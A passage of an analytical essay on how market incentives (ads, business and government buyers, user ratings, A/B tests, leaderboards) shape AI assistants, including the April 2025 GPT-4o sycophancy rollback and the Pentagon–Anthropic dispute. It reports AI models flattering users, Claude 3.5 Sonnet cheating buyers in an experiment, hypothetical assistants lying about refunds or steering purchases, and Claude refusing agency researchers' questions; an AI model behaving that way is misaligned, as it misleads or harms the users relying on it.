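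Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when the interests of users and advertisers conflict. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four such experiments on 12 models and found that a request of about 30 tokens from the user removed the sponsor's effect on every model, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful. The replication's main result for GPT-3.5 came within four percentage points of the original, but it also found that the original description left three details unspecified that could invalidate the experiment unnoticed.

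These models could give an unsponsored answer but didn't by default. Knowledgeable users can protect themselves, like the Reddit users who told ChatGPT to stop flattering them, but that doesn't help other users. A slant that a company trains into its model might also be harder to remove than one that disappears when the user asks for a comparison.

Users may dislike ad labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compares responses to the same question, with the same answer and ad, that differ only in the ad's position and label. It was motivated by the concern that an ad inside an answer may read smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. If users rate answers that way, a provider that tunes its product to ratings will learn to hide the ads, which is the practice that misleads users most.

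A label also does not reveal steering that happens before the answer. An assistant helping someone choose a camera might ask about battery life because the sponsor's camera has a good battery, then truthfully recommend that camera based on the user's stated preference. *Selective Elicitation* examines this possibility with a simulated shopping agent. One stated limitation is the lack of evidence about how people would respond, but the method is worrying because the assistant need not say anything false.

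The user may see even less when an agent does the shopping. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI's agent, which can buy things without the user searching for them, has no ads for now, and that OpenAI does not use information from it to target ads elsewhere. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson expects ads aimed at agents to start emerging in 2027. *Time* magazine already sells ads inside pages it formats for bots. Nobody yet knows how much such ads sway an agent, and a user who sees only the finished purchase is unlikely to find out.

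### Can users rely on the promises?

The best argument for ads is that they pay for access. Over a billion people use ChatGPT without paying, and many of them could not afford $20 a month. An honest assistant with a grocery ad underneath is much better for them than no assistant. But this argument doesn't justify slanting the answers, because a company can sell the space below an answer without changing the answer itself.

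A single user would struggle to judge whether OpenAI keeps ads and answers separate, because a slant shows up only across many answers. An auditor could ask the same shopping questions before and after a company starts buying ads, on accounts with and without ads, and see whether that company's products appear more often. With access to OpenAI's systems, the auditor could also check whether ad revenue plays any part in training. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few users dismissing ads, but it gave no figures and did not say what the metrics were. Even if the claim is right, it shows only that people tolerate labeled ads below an answer, not that the answers are independent.

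Separating ads from answers also leaves some of the incentive in place. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so OpenAI earns more from a conversation that ends in a purchase, whatever the answer says about particular brands. It could profit from nudging conversations toward shopping without favoring any sponsor. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and its promise to put trust ahead of revenue would rule it out, but a test that looked only for favored brands would miss it.

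Advertisers may also ask for better results. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) raises doubts about whether the ads bring in enough sales. It also reports that only 43% of eligible US users were seeing them, so OpenAI can grow for a while by showing the same ads to more people. After that, better results will have to come from better targeting or more prominent ads. OpenAI has already begun offering a more active format. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* describes sponsored agents that users can choose to chat with about a company's products.

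The other safeguard is that users will leave if the answers get worse. Search engines are a precedent. In 1998, before Google sold ads, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that ad-funded search engines would be inherently biased toward advertisers and away from consumers. Google then became the world's most popular search engine while funding itself with ads. This supports the defense up to a point, because people evidently find an ad-funded service useful. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that shopping searches are growing at their fastest rate in five years, even with ads in the AI summaries.

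The same history gives less reason to expect users to leave over ads. Ads moved from beside the search results into the AI summaries, and people kept searching. Google reports that sponsored product listings in AI Mode get more clicks than unsponsored ones, and says that users find the ads relevant. They may, but people also click on listings because they are prominent. Search is also an imperfect test of user choice, since a US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. If Salvi and colleagues are right that conversation sells more effectively than ad placement, users who have learned to skip ads in search results may be less protected against advertising by an assistant.

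People who dislike ads have more alternatives among assistants than they had in search, since they can pay for a plan without ads or use Claude. But in Zou's survey, people would pay an average of $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, and moving from Go to ChatGPT's $20 plan costs $12 more. Most of those who object will therefore want an ad-free assistant that is also free. A provider without advertisers loses money on each of them unless they eventually subscribe, so it has less to gain from attracting them than a provider with ads.

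## Companies, operators and governments as choosers

Like advertisers, companies pay for assistants that other people use. They buy AI models to write code, answer customers' questions and help their staff. In 2026 companies overtook consumers as OpenAI's main source of revenue, and they provide about four-fifths of Anthropic's.

OpenAI's figures come mostly from what its executives tell investors. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that consumers brought in about 60% of revenue at the start of 2026. In August she told shareholders that businesses now brought in more than half, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The same article says that business revenue grew by 32% in July and consumer revenue by 20%. CNA's *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* instead gives 20% as the growth of OpenAI's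 total revenue. If business and consumer revenue were equal in June, businesses brought in 52% of July's revenue if IT之家 is right and 55% if CNA is, so the disagreement matters little.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public, and securities law penalizes false statements in a prospectus.

| Company and period | Revenue | Share from businesses | Basis |
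|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, start of 2026 | About $20 billion a year | About 40% | Friar's statement to shareholders |
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | About half by mid-year | Friar's remarks at a conference |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10 billion | More than half | Investor presentation, and remarks by OpenAI's president |
| Anthropic, first half | $16.3 billion | About 80% | Prospectus |

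Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon in its revenue, and OpenAI does not. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors two annualised revenue figures for September, one near $70 billion and one near $50 billion, mainly because it had tried to produce a number comparable with Anthropic's. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. If all of those sales went to businesses, businesses would still account for about 62% of Anthropic's remaining revenue.

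A few of these buyers are very large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $8 billion, or what 46 million people would have paid for a $20 monthly plan over the same period. Anthropic therefore has a much stronger reason to listen to a complaint about a model from one of these customers than from a single subscriber.

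### What business buyers respond to

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's business customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum level of spending over several years.

Usage records are the best evidence of how businesses choose AI models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines purchases through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models. The leading models changed often, and no model led in every kind of work. More firms were using several models than before, but most still concentrated on one. The researchers think this means firms try alternatives and then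 settle, rather than relying on several models for long.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study, found more mixing of models. Applications on OpenRouter commonly used several at once, and developers adopted a new model quickly, with its usage leveling off within weeks. But OpenRouter makes switching easy, so it probably attracts developers who want to switch. A bank that has tested one model for a year and built its software around it may be much slower to switch.

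Price has a moderate effect on usage. Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of demand just above one, so a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10% and leaves spending almost unchanged. When OpenAI cut the price of its cheaper Luna model by 80%, usage rose about tenfold, which would have doubled revenue from the model. An elasticity of 1.1 would predict less than a sixfold rise. The cut probably drew customers from other models as well as encouraging existing customers to use more, and some of the growth would have happened anyway.

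Many businesses have been willing to pay for quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models, which only their developers can run or license, handled about 80% of the traffic. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while open models that performed about 90% as well cost $0.23. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US companies handled only 23% of the traffic, although their total usage was still rising. The 23% excludes other companies' closed models, so the fall was somewhat smaller than it looks. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, found that closed models kept the work that brings in money, while open models dominated cheap, high-volume tasks. Over half of the use of open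 models was for role-play and storytelling.

The split of companies' spending between closed providers also changes. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports an OpenRouter analysis of about 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Anthropic received three-quarters of their spending on the two at the start of 2026, but by September the split was roughly even. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credited a new model and better coding tools. Both companies' sales were growing fast, so much of OpenAI's gain may have come from new spending rather than from companies spending less on Anthropic.

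These studies show businesses responding to capability and price. None measures whether a model is honest, but a business that needs honest answers can test for them in a way a single user can't. Suppose a provider quietly starts sending some questions to a cheaper model, and the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 7%. Someone who asks 50 questions a month would expect 3.5 errors instead of 2.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even if they caught every error. A company that checks 10,000 answers would find about 700 errors instead of 500, far more than chance would explain. In the earlier inequality, *n* (the fraction who notice) is close to one for such a buyer, and *V* (what the customer is worth) may be millions of dollars, so a provider has strong reason not to cheat it on anything it measures.

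### The operator between provider and user

When a business puts a model into a product for its customers, it becomes an operator, and those customers use a model they did not choose.

1. The operator picks the model, often through a cloud company, and pays according to use.
2. It writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They can give the assistant a name, limit its subjects and tell it how to treat customers, who normally can't see them.
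3. It keeps the customer's account, the record of the conversation and the payment.
4. It can replace the model overnight without changing the assistant's name.

A customer who gets a bad answer from a bank's assistant may not know whether OpenAI's model wrote it or Anthropic's. Someone using ChatGPT can easily switch to another assistant, but the bank's customer would in effect have to switch banks, which is a lot of trouble to go to because of a chatbot. The customer can complain to the bank, but the model's provider hears about the problem only if the bank cares enough to raise it.

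Providers limit what operators can do. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, allows operators to restrict and adjust Claude's behavior but not to turn it against users. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, regardless of the operator's instructions, so they can look elsewhere. It also should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their own interests with tactics such as false urgency, or help the operator break consumer protection law. An operator may call the assistant Aria and keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude should not directly deny being Claude.

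OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI says it will not allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. In late 2025, it made further promises for its own consumer products, including that people would be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behavior. It encouraged but did not require businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles, and pointed out that people can always use ChatGPT directly.

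That last reassurance relies on partner choice. It works for general questions but not for someone who needs a particular shop's assistant, because ChatGPT cannot issue the shop's refund. Anthropic's rules address this conflict more directly, though the user still depends on the model to follow them.

Models may not always do so. In Erlei's market experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated buyers when told only to maximize the seller's earnings. That model is older than the constitution, and the setting was an economic game. A better test would give current models the same questionable instructions in the same customer-service role and count how often each misleads the customer.

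### An assistant that discourages refunds

An online shop might tell its assistant to discourage refunds, which could mean several things. The assistant might offer store credit first and pay the refund if the customer declines, which neither provider would have much reason to forbid. It might not mention refunds unless the customer uses the word, which is harder to judge. Or it might falsely tell customers that the deadline has passed, which Anthropic's rules on honesty and consumer law clearly prohibit.

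Suppose a shop owes $60 refunds to 1,000 customers a month. An honest assistant pays out $60,000. A lying one persuades 400 of them to give up, which saves the shop $24,000. If a tenth of those 400 find out and never return, and each was worth $200 in future profit, the shop loses $8,000 and gains $16,000 overall. The shop profits from the lying as long as fewer than 30% of the 400 find out and leave.

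Suppose the shop can choose between two equally capable models, one that refuses to lie and one that lies when told to. It would pay up to $16,000 a month more for the obedient one. Although the shop is a careful, well-informed buyer, its choice rewards the less trustworthy model. The 40 customers who caught the lie have punished the shop, but the model's provider has lost almost nothing.

The law can make lying unprofitable. If each discovered lie also cost the shop more than $400 in compensation and fines, the shop would want a model that refused to lie. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot misinformed him about a refund. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. Even without liability, most shops have many more reasons to want an honest assistant than a dishonest one, since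 an assistant that invents a generous refund policy costs them money. The danger is limited to questions where the operator gains from the customer's mistake, but those are often the questions where the customer most needs an honest answer.

### Employers and device makers

An employer that chooses an assistant for its staff depends on the quality of their work, so it will want accurate answers, reliable service and protection for its secrets, and it can negotiate for them. Mint reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase works with OpenAI and Anthropic and has access to both companies' cybersecurity models, which an ordinary subscriber could not arrange.

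But employees' interests differ from their employer's on some subjects. An employee who asks the company's assistant whether the law entitles them to overtime pay wants a frank answer and a private conversation, and the employer may want neither. Employees can use a personal assistant for such questions, if they think of it, but their employer has no reason to drop a model for being quietly unhelpful about overtime.

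Device makers choose AI models for people who may not realize it. Apple agreed in January 2026 to base the next version of its assistant, Siri, on Google's Gemini models, so many people will use Gemini while thinking of it as Siri. Apple has a reputation to protect and can test models far better than its customers can, but it may also consider what the supplier charges or pays. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari.

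Defaults are valuable because people seem to prefer the products they know, and a default determines which products they get to know. In an experiment on web search by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so few people seemed to be using Google against their will. But when the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many users did not change it back. Of the users they paid to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it.

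Cloud companies have similar power over business buyers. They sell Anthropic's models alongside their own, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could favor their own products in price or placement.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Unlike most customers, governments can do more than stop using an assistant. Over the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks collapsed.

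OpenAI said that its own agreement, which set off the boycott of ChatGPT, also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes and excluded autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI largely accepted the law as the limit, while Anthropic had asked for limits that would hold even if the law changed.

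On March 3, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label let the department bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the government's supply chain risk designations of Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, a customer can reject a supplier's terms and a supplier can reject a customer's demands, which biologists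 would call partner choice, but the government can't use its other powers to punish the refusal, which they would call a sanction.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law defines a supply chain risk more broadly, and the majority held that the department did not have to show hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two pieces of evidence. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation because it would breach the company's terms of use. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable.

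The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, and it also counted Claude's refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved them. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

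On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. In the meantime, the second designation stands, and contractors have to remove Claude from military work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

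On CNBC on November 20, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described what the department wants. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which covers much more than the two uses at the center of the talks. He has an interest in making the terms sound unreasonable, but he clearly stated his principle that a military supplier should not decide which lawful operations its product supports.

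So the Pentagon selects for obedience, as Cowen predicted military buyers would. It has a serious argument, since soldiers need equipment that works every time and an assistant that stops halfway through an operation is plainly unreliable. The Pentagon also evidently valued Claude's abilities, because it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. But people under surveillance have no say in the purchase. Limits like Anthropic's protect them, much as a rule against lying protects the shop's customers, and both make the model less attractive to the buyer.

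National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the reasoning behind the designation against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A provider that writes limits on use into its contracts now risks losing government contractors as customers, as well as the government itself.

Anthropic could afford that risk. Even at its full $200 million, the Pentagon contract was only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.5 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, when it was under the designation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Most of Anthropic's other customers evidently did not mind its refusal enough to leave. A smaller company that sold mainly to defense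 contractors would have faced a much harder choice.

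## How a user's choice reaches the next model

A cleaner fish that attracts more clients eats better and can leave more young, which inherit its genes and so resemble it. With an AI assistant, the provider instead decides what the next model will be like, and users influence that decision through four channels: the money they pay, the ratings they give, the tests companies run on them with different versions of a model, and the features that rival companies copy.

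### Four channels

Revenue, the channel Cowen described on Marginal Revolution, pays for the computing power that trains and runs later models. But a subscription fee carries almost no information about what the customer liked. Someone who pays for candid advice and someone who pays for help with spreadsheets each add $20 to the budget, and the provider can spend it on something neither of them wanted. Revenue therefore makes a provider bigger, but passes on a trait only if the provider decides to keep it. Popularity also attracts investors. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a company that needs billions of dollars from investors and has to keep increasing the number of people who use and pay for ChatGPT.

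Ratings carry more information. When a company trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as in the earlier booking example, the next model learns fairly faithfully to do what earned good ratings, but that is pleasing people when they first read an answer.

OpenAI also learned from comparisons, in which ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Schechner, Jin and Hagey's Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, says that ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day and that engineers used the results to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the finished model so much that engineers kept using the method, although some colleagues had warned that overusing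 it could make models unsafe.

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some of its users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. If the new version does better, all users get it. Of the four channels, this one passes on a model's traits most faithfully, because the winning version itself becomes the next model, including traits that nobody measured. It is also the closest to selective breeding, since engineers create the candidates and choose the measure of success.

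Rivals can copy a popular assistant by imitating its features or by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* counts distillation and deployment among the ways a line of models replicates. Copying passes on tone, length, format and other traits visible in the answers, but much less of what the answers don't show, such as how carefully the first company checked its model or how it handles users' data.

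### Selection and retraining

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of choosing among variants from the effect of changes in the variants themselves. Let *z* be a trait, such as an assistant's candor on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the factor by which its use grows over some period. A bar over a letter marks an average across all use of assistants at the start of the period. The change in average candor is

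Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term is selection, and its covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if the more candid assistants grow faster. The second term is change in transmission, where Δ*z* is the change in one assistant's candor between versions and E means the average. The equation holds because each assistant's share of use is multiplied by *w*/*w̄* while its candor becomes *z* + Δ*z*, so the new average candor is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*))/*w̄*. Subtracting the old average, *z̄*, leaves (E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*)/*w̄* plus the second term, and E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄* is the covariance.

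Take an invented market with two assistants. Users favor the candid one, but its provider retrains it to be a little less candid.

| | First assistant | Second assistant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use before | 50% | 50% | |
| Candor before | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Growth factor | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of use after | 60% | 40% | |
| Candor after | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Selection adds ½ · (0.2 · 0.2) + ½ · (−0.2 · −0.2) = 0.04. Retraining subtracts ½ · 1.2 · 0.1 = 0.06. Average candor falls by 0.02, even though many users moved to the more candid assistant. If the provider had lowered its assistant's candor by only about 0.07, the two effects would have cancelled.

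Retraining the first assistant had a larger effect because more people used it. If the second provider had lowered its assistant's candor by 0.1 instead, the market's average candor would have fallen by 0.04. When users gather around one good assistant, its provider gains more influence over that average and can raise or lower it. For example, retraining the first assistant to a candor of 0.9 would have raised the average by 0.06.

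Revenue and changes in market share belong to the first term, while ratings, A/B tests and copying belong to the second because they change the models themselves. One person can push the two terms in opposite directions, for example by switching to an assistant known for frank advice and then giving unwelcome advice a thumbs down.

Changing the models can also be much quicker than waiting for users to switch assistants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three ways in which a line of AI systems could adapt. In Darwinian evolution, the better systems multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, they also pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. An A/B test works rather like agent-directed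 evolution, except that engineers produce and judge the variants. But the paper measures adaptation by growth, so if flattery makes an assistant grow, a faster process will produce flattery sooner.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users' approval changing a model is an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI explained the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025).

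OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. In training, it scored responses on several things, including whether they were correct, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The April 2025 update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked good alone. One change added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

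Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, with generally good results. It also ran safety tests, which at that time focused on the harm a malicious user could do. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step that employees called a "vibe check", and some of them said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

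OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over a few people's unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they said. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal and was told the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

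In its first report, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its second report, it also acknowledged that the update could have validated people's doubts, fueled their anger or encouraged impulsive actions.

### What the A/B test measured

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a somewhat different account of the same weeks. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the few that scored best for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. By then, OpenAI considered the rate at which people returned daily or weekly an important measure of success.

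The two accounts disagree about the warnings. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI knows its own records better than any reporter, but it also had a reason to describe the warnings as vague. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's manner had doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements.

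An A/B test can detect a small gain in how many users return but miss a rare harm. Suppose a company gives each of two versions to 100,000 people, and 50% of those with the old version and 51% of those with the new one return the next day. Chance usually produces differences of about 0.2 points in a test of this size, so a one-point gain is clear evidence that the new version brings people back. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, about 70 people in each group would show such signs. Even if the new version raised that number to 85, the difference could easily be chance. If those 85 people came back every day, the test would count them as successes. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

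The rollback also removed less sycophancy than it appeared to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had counted GG among the versions that were too sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It is unclear from these cases how often the updates caused a crisis, since some of the people might have become ill anyway.

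OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

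Some later decisions fit these promises. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. In other cases, the pressure to keep people using the product delayed changes. Safety researchers had suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not act on the idea until months later, after it had heard how badly some users were affected.

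By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been so strong. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on users' feedback and could now benefit from the engagement it produced. He may be right, because a company that tests for sycophancy can use ratings more safely than one that doesn't. But the order of events suggests that companies become less cautious when a rival is gaining.

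### Public leaderboards

Providers also learn what people like from public votes. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A 38-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Journalists and companies pay attention to the ranking. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman's December memo said OpenAI should be at the top of it.

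A company can climb the ranking without making a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

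The identical copies' scores had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the best of 27 identical, independently tested models would score about 20 points too high by luck alone. This advantage is smaller for versions of the same model, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimates that 27 related versions increase the lead needed to be convincing as much as 5 to 19 unrelated models would. Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighboring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses test questions rather than votes. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even before accounting for hidden versions.

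Singh and colleagues also found that companies can train models specifically for the Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models whose trained parameters anyone can download had together received less than a third. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest, but their simple experiment with identical copies is still hard to dismiss.

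Sometimes the model that people vote for is not the one that the public gets. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. They also reported adding the version that Meta had released for download and changing their policy.

The Arena has since become a large business. It took the name Arena in January 2026 and raised $150 million that month. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that by June it was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. He also told voters that they were "guiding AI towards your values". Much of that guidance goes through a paid service. AI companies and other businesses buy analyses of how models perform with Arena's users (The Next Web, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone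 uses*, 2026), and customers also get samples of the feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Arena therefore earns money from companies that it ranks. It has a strong reason to keep the ranking credible, since nobody would pay for meaningless votes, but it also has a reason not to offend its largest customers.

In July 2026, Arena also tried to measure what voters miss by introducing a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. AI agents checked more than two million claims from real conversations and judged 87% of those in ordinary text conversations to be true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate. Voters' preference for new models had risen at nearly every company, but Arena found that only OpenAI's models had also become steadily more accurate. People generally preferred Anthropic's models to OpenAI's, although OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.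 The checking agents can make mistakes, and Arena admits that they are more pedantic than most people would be. Still, the result suggests that a provider could work for years on what voters like without making its answers more accurate.

Accuracy counts for 25% of the combined ranking, which Arena considers enough to keep an unreliable model away from the top. But users have to turn that ranking on, and the default ranking still uses only votes. Models differed even more in candor in another Arena test. When staff gave more than 80 models questions based on nonsense, the share of answers with a clear objection ranged from 2% to 91% across models.

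### How far developers can override users

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update shows that a developer can quickly act against its own measurements. Users in the A/B test had preferred the new version, yet OpenAI withdrew it within four days of starting the rollout. Users caused the rollback too, but by complaining publicly rather than by leaving.

A developer can also make its assistant more candid than users want, but it loses some use by doing so. Suppose two assistants with equal shares both have a candor of 0.4. One provider raises its assistant's candor to 0.6, and its use shrinks by a factor of 0.8 while its rival's grows by a factor of 1.2. Selection contributes nothing in the first period, because the assistants started out equally candid, and the retraining adds ½ · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.08. Average candor rises to 0.48 although the provider has lost a fifth of its use. If the same growth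 rates continue and neither provider changes its assistant again, the average falls to 0.46 in the next period and to about 0.42 four periods after that, when the more candid assistant has only 8% of the market. The provider can keep its assistant more candid than users want only as long as it can sustain the loss of use, unless users come to value the added candor.

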